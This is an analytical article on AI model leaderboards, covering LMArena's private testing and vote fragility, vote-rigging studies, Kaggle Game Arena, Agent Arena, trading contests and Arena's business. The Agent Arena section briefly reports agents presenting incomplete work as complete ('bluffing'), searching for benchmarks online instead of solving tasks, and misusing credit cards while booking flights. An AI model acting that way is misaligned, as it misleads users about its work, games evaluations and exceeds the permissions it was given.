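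Singh and colleagues conclude that training on arena data helps models on the arena without making them better in general. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The objection is fair about the size of the gain, but ArenaHard's rankings had closely matched the arena's, so some benefit with human voters is likely. MMLU is also a poor measure of how well a model handles everyday requests, so part of the gain may have been an improvement users would welcome.

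Models also left the site unevenly. By the team's count, LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 88% of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 80% of proprietary ones, a fairly small difference. The effect on scores may matter more, because visitors ask about different things each year and a retired model keeps a score based on old questions. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation with four invented models and invented win rates. They shifted the questions from one kind of task to another and retired one model halfway, and the final order of the models changed. The simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it distorted LMArena's.

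### Why the best of several scores is too high

Publishing only the best result misleads readers even if every test was fair. Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants. Each measured rating equals the true rating plus an error, because the site has a limited number of votes. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s.

The chance that one error is smaller than x standard deviations is Φ(x), which any statistics table lists. The chance that all N errors are smaller is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times:

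P(best error < x·s) = Φ(x)^N

With ten variants, this reaches 50% at x = 1.5. Half the time, then, the best of ten equal variants has a rating at least 1.5s too high. Averaging over all possible outcomes gives the expected excess:

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score | Excess if s = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54s | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00s | 20 points |
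| 50 | 2.25s | 22 points |

When s is 10 points, the 95% margin is about 20 points either way. A model reaches that margin after roughly 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents. A developer that tested 27 equally strong variants with that many votes each and announced only the best score would overstate its model's score by about 20 points. On Arena's autumn 2026 board, an extra 20 points would move the 12th-placed model above the 4th.

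In March 2025, the Cohere team entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B on LMArena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. With margins of error of about 20 points, two identical models will differ by 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. But a developer that published only the higher score would have gained four places from noise.

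The team also entered two different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. This gap is about twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred one version. If so, a developer that picks the higher-scoring version benefits from a real difference as well as from luck. If the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement errors do too, the winner will score about 22 points above the average variant. About 11 of those points will remain after further voting.

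### Arena's reply and its new rules

LMArena disputed most of the critique within weeks, starting with the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points from testing 20 in the main text. LMArena pointed out that such figures come from a simulation whose spread the researchers chose. By the formula above, those gains would require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than voting noise.

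LMArena estimates the excess at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, because s is about 6 points with 3,000 votes, which gives an excess of 14, and ties reduce the noise a little. LMArena is therefore right that luck alone can't produce a 100-point gain, although 11 points can still move a model up several places near the top.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) agree with LMArena in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that developers can't benefit from luck in private tests if the public ranking uses only fresh votes. If the site adds fresh votes to the old ones, a score inflated by luck falls more slowly. A model that starts 20 points too high after 1,200 test votes would still be 7 or 8 points too high after another 2,000 votes. Launch announcements and news stories come at the beginning, when the error is largest.

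LMArena and *The Leaderboard Illusion* differed on the share of data that open models received mostly because they counted different models as open. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and accused its critics of putting it at 8.8%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other downloadable models, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena explained that it deliberately shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy the site more that way. This is sensible for a popular chat site, but less so as a way to use votes for measurement. Singh and colleagues also saw no evidence that the site was following its published method of favouring the most informative match-ups.

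LMArena denied having a secret policy or favourites. It said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine variants for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old rules were unclear about this. Even if any developer can test variants, this mainly helps those who know about the option and have many variants to test.

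LMArena has since changed several rules. It first promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under its policy of 30 April 2026, Arena marks the score of any model with pre-release votes as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. It also removes a launched model from the leaderboard unless the developer keeps it available to outside programmers for at least 30 days. Arena now lists retired models on a public website.

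The new rules still let developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena defends private testing by arguing that companies try out many versions anyway, and that the site gives the public a say in which ones go forward. Such testing is a large part of what the site does, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models.

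Arena could keep the tests and publish how many variants each developer tried. Readers could then estimate how much of an early score might be luck, and no company would have to reveal an unfinished model.

### A lead that two votes can overturn

The top rank can be unstable even without private testing. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the smallest set whose removal would change the leader. Removing just two votes moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another and into first place.

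The team couldn't try removing every combination of votes, since there are about 1.65 billion possible pairs alone. Instead, it estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the whole ranking. The recalculation confirmed every reversal in the study, but the method may miss some that would take even fewer votes.

In both votes, the second-placed GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Upsets like these affect a rating more than other losses do, because the Bradley-Terry model gives them a low probability. Even so, if a model has 5,000 votes against equal opponents, removing a loss in a battle it had a 90% chance of winning raises its rating by only about an eighth of a point. Two votes can therefore reverse only a lead of a fraction of a point. The two versions of GPT-4 were effectively tied, although the table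 ranked one above the other.

The team ran the same check on other contests:

| Contest | Results removed to change the leader | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
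| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The basketball ranking was more fragile than most of the AI rankings, even though basketball games have referees and the score decides who won. Close competition alone can therefore make a ranking fragile, even without careless voting.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's top ranks were stable because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully written questions. That may have helped, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and the team found that a ranking's sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores. A wide gap at the top would make the top ranks stable whoever was judging.

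The team also found this problem in ranks based on confidence intervals, which allow ties. In some cases, removing a few votes left a sole leader tied for first place.

### Rigged votes, extra entrants and chosen questions

Anyone can add votes to Arena, though nobody outside the company can delete them. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate by Rui Min and colleagues that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. So few are enough because a model's rating depends mainly on its own battles. A model with 40,000 votes would need roughly 800 extra wins to rise by 7 points, regardless of how many votes the other models had.

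An attacker who wants to rig the rankings has to know which anonymous answer came from which model. Another team, which included Arena's founders Chiang and Angelopoulos, found that an attacker could often identify the model. The team recommended that the site make voters log in, limit how fast they can vote and look for suspicious patterns. Arena already uses bot detection and other checks of this kind.

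*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studied three kinds of manipulation using about 100,000 public votes covering 55 models. In strategic voting, a model's supporters vote for it and vote against its rivals when those rivals face other models. This raised some models by up to 20 places when the rigged votes equalled 10% of the total. Rigged votes equal to less than 2% of the total were often enough to raise a model by two or three places.

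In strategic prompting, supporters ask the kinds of questions their favourite model handles well, then vote honestly for the better answer. In the simulation, extra prompts in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. Such votes are hard to filter out because a real Hungarian speaker would vote the same way.

In strategic nomination, someone who wants to raise a favoured model's rank enters extra copies of another model, one that the favoured model beats more often than its rivals do. Suppose A and B are tied, and model C loses to A 80% of the time but to B only 60% of the time. Each added copy of C brings A more wins than it brings B, so A moves ahead. This couldn't happen if the Bradley-Terry formula described voters perfectly, because models with equal ratings would do equally well against C. The tactic works because real models have particular strengths. Ten added copies usually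 raised the favoured model by one to seven places, and in one case by 15.

Fleisig and colleagues trace the weakness to a similarity between Bradley-Terry rankings and the Borda count, an election method that gives a candidate points for each rival a voter ranks lower. Political scientists have documented strategic voting and strategic nomination in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections.

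Combining nomination with prompting raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten. The easiest models to raise were those just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores, where a small gain in points moves a model up many places.

These results are more worrying for Arena's smaller boards than for its main one. The effort required grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes, and 2% of the 9.24 million votes on the text board would be about 185,000. Several specialised boards have about as many votes as the test data. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test this on the live site, so nobody knows how much of it Arena's filters would have caught.

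A developer can also enter copies of its own model. Hays and colleagues prove that this can help the developer even if every voter behaves exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters a second copy, it has two of the 11 entries and its chance rises to 18%. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, adding a single copy moved some models up by seven places or more. Unlike private testing, this method still works with fresh votes, because all the copies are public and chance affects each copy's score separately.

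The proposed remedy is to make developers rank their own models in advance. If a model then scores above one its developer ranked higher, the site lowers its score to match. Suppose a developer enters copies X and Y and ranks X first. If X scores 1,490 and Y scores 1,510, the site lowers Y to 1,490. If the scores are reversed, nothing changes. Either way, the developer's best score is X's, so entering Y doesn't help. A developer that misjudges its own models could drag down the better one's score, so a variant of the rule ignores the developer's order once the votes clearly separate the two.

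Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by strong models. This cut the largest rise from strategic nomination from 15 places to eight, but the average rise went up slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the change would curb large jumps but not small ones. Against strategic prompting, they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. The organiser would then have to decide how much Hungarian should count compared with English, which on Arena currently depends on who uses the site.

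### What rules can fix

A simple remedy for the Maverick problem is to rank only the model that the public gets. LMSYS (2024) had already promised to list only models that outsiders could use, but the experimental Maverick appeared anyway, so someone also has to check that the ranked model is the public one. This is easy for a downloadable model, because the site can run the public files itself. It is harder when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it could send the arena's prompts to a special version.

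Scoring a model on fresh votes after private testing can remove the effect of lucky test results, and requiring developers to rank their own entries can remove most of the benefit of entering copies of a model. Logins and better detection would make rigging more expensive. None of these measures would stop a developer from training a model to please voters.

Better rules can't separate models that are almost equally good, either. If ten honest developers each entered an identical model, and each rating had a margin of error of 6 points either way, the leader would on average be rated almost 5 points above its true rating and 1.6 points ahead of second place. Chance inflates the highest of the ten ratings just as it inflates the best of one developer's variants, and the leader's developer can still announce that it came first. Four times as many votes would halve those gaps, but chance would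 still put one model first.

A shared first place would describe this result correctly, but Arena no longer awards one.

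## How newer contests compare with the crowd-voted arena

Several newer contests rank models by outcomes that don't depend on opinion instead of by votes. In Google's Kaggle Game Arena, models play chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. Training a model to please voters doesn't help it win at chess, because the rules decide who wins. In Alpha Arena, the research firm Nof1 gave models money to trade with. Composite indexes, such as Epoch's, merge several benchmarks into one score. Arena itself has moved partway from votes to outcomes with Agent Arena, its leaderboard for models that carry out tasks.

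| Contest | What decides the result | What the audience sees | Trials behind a rank | What first place shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's text board | Visitors' blind votes | A table of scores | Usually thousands of votes per model | Visitors preferred its answers |
| Game Arena chess knockout, August 2025 | The rules of chess | Three days of streamed games | About four games per match | It won that bracket |
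| Game Arena leaderboards, February 2026 | The rules of each game | Tables and streamed highlights | 40 chess games or 20,000 poker hands per pair | It did best against this field at this game |
| Agent Arena | Users' reactions and logged errors | Tables of scores and costs | Over a million sessions across all models | It did best on the chosen signals |
| Alpha Arena, first season | Market prices | Each model's profit or loss | One run of 17 days | It made the most money in those 17 days |
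| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | The scoring rules of nine benchmarks | One total per model | Nine benchmarks | It had the highest weighted average |

### A chess knockout and the league table behind it

Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025 with a three-day chess knockout between eight general-purpose language models. Kaggle worked hard to attract an audience. Chess.com's launch report, *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), lists the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura as live commentator, the YouTuber Levy Rozman for daily recaps and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, for a closing review. Viewers could read the models' reasoning about their moves. According to Wind's *2025 Kaggle Game Arena Chess Exhibition Tournament* (2025), they saw sped-up replays of a small random sample of the games.

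Each knockout match had four games, with a sudden-death game if the score was 2–2. The leaderboard was separate from the knockout. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* described the knockout as a fun exhibition and said the final ranking would use over a hundred games between every pair of models.

The difference matters a lot. Suppose that one model would beat another in 60% of games. Ignore draws, and treat the tiebreak as an ordinary fifth game. The better model then wins the match if it would win at least three games out of five, which has a probability of:

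0.6^5 + 5 × 0.6^4 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6^3 × 0.4^2 = 0.68

The weaker model therefore advances almost a third of the time, but after 100 games the better model leads about 97% of the time. A knockout also repeats the risk in every round, so a model that would win 60% of games against any opponent has only a 32% chance of winning the three matches needed for the title.

Kaggle played fewer games than Google had promised. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) quotes the organisers as saying they ran at least 40 games per pairing, most of them out of public view. After 40 games, the better model in the example leads about 87% of the time.

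OpenAI's o3 won the knockout, taking all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Gemini 2.5 Pro then beat o4-mini 3.5–0.5 for third place, as Chess.com reported in *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*.

The first two places on the leaderboard matched the knockout result. Chessdom reports estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. The only figures for the next two places come from a blog post, Tontuf Techies' *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025), which lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1343 and o4-mini at 1109. The blog is a weak source, since it puts o3 at 2,500, but if its other figures are right, the leaderboard and the knockout had the same top four in the same order.

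The small sample did little harm because the models were so unequal. If the estimated ratings behave like Elo ratings, o3's 291-point lead over Grok 4 means it would win about 84% of their games and 97% of four-game matches. Kaggle had also used its own earlier tests to seed the bracket, which kept the strongest models apart until late in the event. The same format would barely distinguish the top models on Arena's text board, where a model with a 7-point lead would win a four-game match about 52% of the time.

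Viewers could still get the wrong impression from early results. After the first day, Pinhata (2025) judged in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* that Grok 4 had played the best chess so far, but the model lost the final 4–0 two days later.

The news coverage was mostly about the companies. The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI* mentioned the rivalry between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and Musk's remark that xAI had spent "almost no effort on chess". *ChatGPT defeats Grok 4 to win chess tournament for AI* (Xuan Binh, 2025) noted that OpenAI had announced GPT-5 about an hour before the final, although the older o3 won. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have credited the win to GPT-5.

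The ranking was also a poor guide to how well the models played. Carlsen rated o3 at about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800. These ratings were roughly 500 to 600 points below the leaderboard's estimates, which Kaggle had calculated from games against the chess engine Stockfish at several strengths. In *LLM chess*, McShane (2025) called the quality of play woeful. In one game of the final, o3 gave away its queen on move 12 and still won. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 lost all four of its games because it couldn't find a legal move in four attempts, so the contest partly measured whether a model could keep track of the board at all.

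Models have improved a lot since then. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon played legal moves 99.8% of the time on a hobbyist's site, ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, and was rated 2243 on the scale of the chess site Lichess. That rating was based on 13 games, with a 95% confidence interval of 2038 to 2449. The site also ranked the model's "medium" setting above its "high" one, which could easily be luck.

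### Poker, Werewolf and a different winner

Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026, with another three days of streaming. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced that Nakamura would return, along with the poker players Nick Schulman, Doug Polk and Liv Boeree. The top eight models on the poker leaderboard entered a knockout, and Kaggle planned to withhold the full leaderboard until after the final. That makes sense for a broadcast, since few people would watch a final if they already knew which model was better.

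*Game Arena*, the technical report on these contests (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), describes the brackets as "provided for public communication" and instead bases its analysis on a round-robin in which every model played every other model.

In chess, each pair of models again played 40 games. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1,325 points and Gemini 3 Flash second with 1,297, on a scale that sets the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero. Both scores had a margin of error of roughly 100 points either way. A 28-point lead means winning about 54% of games, and confirming a lead that small would take around 600 games between the two models. When the researchers made every game start from one of 20 popular openings, Flash finished 10 points ahead of Pro. Third-placed o3 was about 300 points behind in both versions, so Google's two models were clearly the best of the group, but the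 results don't establish which of them is better.

The second version also tested whether models were only repeating memorised openings, since they strongly favoured the Sicilian Defence when they could choose. The overall ranking barely changed. Stockfish's evaluations showed the models roughly level in the opening, with gaps appearing later, when positions are much less likely to match anything in their training data. These results are good evidence that memory of famous openings did not decide the ranking.

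Poker needs far more trials because a player can do everything right and lose to better cards. Game Arena reduced the luck by playing each shuffled sequence of 100 hands twice, with the two models swapping seats and cards the second time. Each pair played 20,000 hands, and each model 180,000. The score is the number of big blinds (a forced bet of fixed size) that a model won per 100 hands:

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | 95% interval |
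|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47 | 40 to 54 |
| o3 | 30 | 22 to 38 |
| Grok 4 | 27 | 15 to 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 12 to 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 | −19 to −11 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | −103 to −87 |

An earlier contest, PokerBattle, had much less data. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that o3 had won the five-day event between nine models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put it at about 3,800 hands per model. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so GPT-5.2's margin of 7 would have been about 48 with 3,800 hands, too wide to distinguish a 17-point lead over o3 from chance.

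Even with 180,000 hands, a model's rank depends on how the organisers add up the results. Grok 4 came third although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from heavy wins over weak players, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. Different opponents would have changed its score, for the same reason that entering copies of a weak model can lift a favoured model on Arena.

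If every model plays the same opponent, its score doesn't depend on which other models entered. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) does this by having language models play a superhuman poker program. It also uses a statistical correction for luck, which needs only a tenth as many hands for the same precision. But the program approximates a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that rivals can't exploit, so the test barely measures skill at exploiting a weak player's mistakes. Game Arena rewards that skill and helps models learn it by revealing both players' cards after every hand. The two contests could therefore rank the same models differently without either being wrong.

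Werewolf has rules too, but its outcome depends on persuasion. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the group debates and votes on whom to throw out. A model therefore wins partly by sounding convincing to other models, which is similar to the problem with human voters. The organisers also adjusted the rules until villagers won 56.7% of games in which Gemini 3 Pro played every part, down from 73.4% under the standard rules. Gemini 3 Pro then came first on the Werewolf leaderboard. Playing every part in those earlier games gave it no direct advantage, but rules tuned to the way one model plays may suit that model.

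Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that models' strength is not consistent across games. In the 2026 results, Gemini 3 Pro was first at chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten at poker, where it folded too often. These results don't support Google's claim at the 2025 launch that games give a robust signal of "general problem-solving intelligence".

### Agent Arena's randomised sessions

People who use AI agents usually want a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a repaired program, and they are unlikely to do the whole job twice to compare two models. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, therefore dispenses with paired votes. Arena draws a model at random for each session and records how the session goes. At launch it used five signals:

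- whether the user marked the task as a success or a failure;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint;
- whether the model carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction;
- how quickly it recovered after one of its commands failed;
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, the score is an average treatment effect, the quantity that medical researchers estimate when they give patients a drug or a placebo at random:

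effect of model A = average outcome with A − average outcome across all models

If three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, the average is 60% and their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. Arena averaged each model's effects on the five signals to get its overall score. On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 first with +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol second with +10.86%, based on 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models.

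These scores are as relative as Arena's ratings. If a fourth model entered the example and completed only 20% of tasks, the average would fall to 50% and the first three models would each gain 10 points, even though their own completion rates hadn't changed.

Random assignment gives each model a similar mix of users and tasks, and with this many sessions, chance differences are small. If people chose their own models, professionals might take their hardest jobs to the best one, which would then fail more often than a weaker model that got easy jobs.

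It can't make the signals valid, though, because a user who approves a finished report may not have noticed that a section is missing. Arena found cases of agents presenting incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A model that bluffs well could earn both a success mark and some praise. Kapoor and colleagues took a different approach in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), which standardises how researchers test agents and publishes all the logs. Reading the logs with AI help, they found behaviour that they could not have detected from scores alone, such as agents searching for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, or misusing credit cards while booking flights.

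The signals on corrections and failed commands have a subtler weakness, because they count only sessions in which something went wrong. Arena assigns tasks at random, but each model's own mistakes determine which of its sessions count. Suppose models A and B each get 100 similar tasks, ten of them hard. A fails at first on the ten hard tasks and fixes five after a correction, a rate of 50%. B fails at first on the same ten and on 30 easy ones, then fixes four of the hard tasks and 27 of the easy ones, a rate of 78%. B looks much better at taking corrections, although A fixed more of the hard tasks and left five tasks unfinished, compared with B's nine.

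Arena revised the method on 18 November 2026 and now publishes separate indexes for different kinds of work. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board that day but came seventh in coding. We would expect such a difference if being pleasant to chat with and being good at programming are different abilities.

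Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first on task completion with 1,346, and Fable was second with 1,338. Fable's large lead on the overall index must therefore come mostly from the other things it counts, which are praise, response to corrections and reliability with commands. The median task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet. A company that cares mainly about getting tasks done might reasonably choose Sonnet, and Arena deserves credit for publishing the completion scores and costs that support that choice.

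### Trading contests and composite indexes

Alpha Arena judged models by their trading results instead of crowd votes. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade on their own for 17 days. According to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, Alibaba's Qwen gained 22.3% and DeepSeek was the only other model to make a profit. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* lists losses of $3,081 for Claude, $4,531 for Grok, $5,671 for Gemini and $6,267 for ChatGPT.

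Profit is an objective score, but 17 days of it is very weak evidence of skill. Investors often measure skill by the Sharpe ratio, the yearly return above a safe investment divided by how much that return fluctuates. A trader with a ratio of 1, a respectable record, would beat the safe investment over 17 days only about 59% of the time. The number of trades adds little evidence, because Gemini's 238 and Claude's 38 all took place in the same market over the same two and a half weeks. A poker organiser can deal the same cards again with the seats swapped, but a trading organiser can't rerun the October market.

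In its account of the contest, *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 warns that "early successes may be the result of luck" and promises more statistical rigour in later seasons. Nof1 also found that agents traded too often in early runs and lost their small gains to fees. These findings about behaviour supported much less than the headlines about a Chinese victory claimed.

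Composite indexes are at the other extreme, with many questions and little drama. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The tests are mostly text and in English.

As with Epoch's index, the total can hide uneven scores. In Raschka's example, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0 but scores 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. The total also depends on the choice to weight the categories equally. If knowledge work counted for 70% and the other categories for 10% each, the same model would score about 35.

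The tests change as well. According to Artificial Analysis's list, five of the nine tests in the current version are new since version 4.1.1, and the other four are updates of older tests. A model's total score can therefore change between versions even if the model stays the same. The company treats benchmarks and votes as compatible, and ranks image and video models by blind votes.

### How well the comparisons hold up

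Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that games are more reliable than Chatbot Arena because human and AI judges are subjective, favour long or flattering answers and produce very noisy data. They are right about the bias, since the style of an answer doesn't affect who wins a chess game. Their point about noise applies more to single votes than to the ranking. Arena's leading models have margins of error of 3 to 6 points, while the leaders of Game Arena's chess table have margins of about 100. Chess could still separate most of its entrants because their abilities were so far apart, but that advantage will shrink if the models become closer in ability.

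Games also leave out most of what people use chatbots for. There is no rule for deciding which of two emails is better, so the comparison with games does not refute the defenders' case for voting.

Hugging Face's *Beyond Static Benchmarks* describes Chatbot Arena as very useful for measuring conversation and user preference, but not designed for agents that work on their own for long periods. That is a fair description of the original site. Agent Arena now tests some of this agent work, though a session with a user who keeps correcting the agent is still different from weeks of unsupervised work.

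McShane suggests chess as a standardised test for chatbots, like the SAT for American college applicants. Colleges use the SAT because it helps predict how students will do in their courses, but it is far from clear that chess ratings predict anything similar for AI models. Anthropic's Claude models were near the bottom of the chess table in February 2026, yet newer Claude models took the first three places on Arena's Coding Index in November. The comparison is only suggestive because the versions differ, but a company that used chess ratings to choose a programming assistant would probably have chosen badly.

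*$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* (Asplund, 2026) likens Arena to Nielsen, the company that measures American TV audiences, because Arena collects the public's preferences and sells them back to the industry. The comparison describes the business well but is too generous about the measurement, since Nielsen recruits households to represent the viewing public, while Arena counts votes from whoever turns up. Nielsen's figures also record what people watched, and nobody reads them as a judgment of which programme was best made.

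Orr and Kang's comparison of machine learning with sport fits Game Arena almost literally, since it has a bracket and commentators. The two differ in what a win is meant to show. A football team that wins a cup has achieved its goal, even if it was lucky, and its fans don't conclude that the players have unrelated skills. Google presented its chess matches as evidence about planning and reasoning in science and business, and winning at chess isn't enough to establish those abilities, however many games are played.

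## The money behind the rankings

Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to AI developers, including those whose models it ranks. When the founders announced the company in April 2025, LMArena wrote that it hadn't fully worked out the business model. Eighteen months later, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion:

| Date | Step | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
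| May 2025 | Seed round | $100 million | about $600 million | – |
| September 2025 | Paid evaluations go on sale | – | – | – |
| January 2026 | Series A round | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| June 2026 | Revenue announcement | – | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | Series B round | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

The seed valuation comes from Asplund and is consistent with SiliconANGLE's (2026) report that the valuation had tripled by January. The later valuations appear in *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), published by Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, and in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The venture capital firm a16z was involved before the seed round. According to Latent Space, an a16z investor set up a legal entity for the project and gave it grants before the founders had committed to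 starting a company.

"Annualised" revenue projects a recent period's revenue over a full year, so $100 million means Arena was earning about $8.3 million a month in June. Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, called this a sign of a durable business. But The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) reports that he also told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use. A large developer unhappy with Arena could therefore stop spending almost at once.

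### What developers buy

Arena sells a service called AI Evaluations. According to LMArena's launch announcement, a customer gets a detailed analysis of how Arena's visitors judged its models, representative samples of their feedback and a guaranteed delivery date. Asplund says the price depends on how many battles, votes and prompts the customer uses.

Arena doesn't pay its voters, whereas Mercor charges AI companies $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and PhDs to grade answers. Angelopoulos says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI. But Arena gives visitors free use of expensive models, a large cost that those firms avoid. Most of its seed money was for running these models, according to Latent Space's notes.

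Ranking well on the site can be worth a lot to a developer. In August 2025, Google tested an image model there under the codename Nano Banana. According to the same notes, the episode changed Google's market share overnight and moved billions of dollars in stock. The notes include no figures, and people also liked the model itself, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed.

The public leaderboard is free to read, and LMArena promises to rank every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Latent Space's notes describe the leaderboard as a charity and state that developers can't pay to have a model added or removed. LMArena also promised flexible pricing for nonprofits and for developers of open-weight models.

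Private testing falls somewhere between the free leaderboard and the paid service. In March 2024, long before the company had anything to sell, LMSYS was sharing unreleased models' ratings and up to 20% of the votes with their developers. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since April, mentions no price for private tests and no rule for who goes first when there isn't room for everyone.

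The same policy guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between public models only. Up to 80% could therefore include an unreleased model, although the actual share may be far lower. According to Arena's FAQ, the company may share visitors' conversations with developers after removing identifying details. Many visitors like trying new models early, so they may consider this a fair exchange.

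### The neutrality dispute

In *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, a TechCrunch podcast from March 2026, Bellan (2026) asked Arena's founders how they could build a neutral benchmark when the companies they rank are also their backers. She also asked whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest.

Arena has a conflict of interest by any ordinary definition, since it has a financial reason to keep those companies happy. But calling them "backers" is a little misleading. None of the three is among the investors that LMArena named in January or those named in reports of the October round, so their money seems to come from buying evaluations. Arena is indirectly linked to Anthropic and OpenAI through Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, which jointly led the October round. Lightspeed had led a large investment in Anthropic in 2025 and Khosla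 was an early investor in OpenAI, so their interests at least favour different companies.

Arena responds that it uses the same method for every model. It also points to its own interests. In the founding announcement, LMArena wrote that staying neutral and earning trust "will always be essential to the success of our business". If readers learned that Arena sold places on the leaderboard, they would stop following it, and developers would have little reason to buy anything from the company.

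Arena's need to protect its reputation is a good argument against outright corruption. It is a weaker argument against small favours that outsiders can't see, because these don't reduce trust in Arena. Credit-rating agencies also used to say that their reputations kept them honest, though the banks that created mortgage bonds paid for the ratings. Many bonds with top ratings failed in the 2008 financial crisis.

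Even a small favour could matter at the top of Arena's text board. Suppose a model has 20,000 wins and 20,000 losses against equal opponents. If a filter for suspicious votes wrongly removed 4% of the losses and none of the wins, the model would rise by about 7 points, which was Gemini 4 Carbon's whole lead in November 2026. This could happen without anyone intending it, if staff investigated complaints from big customers more carefully than those from others.

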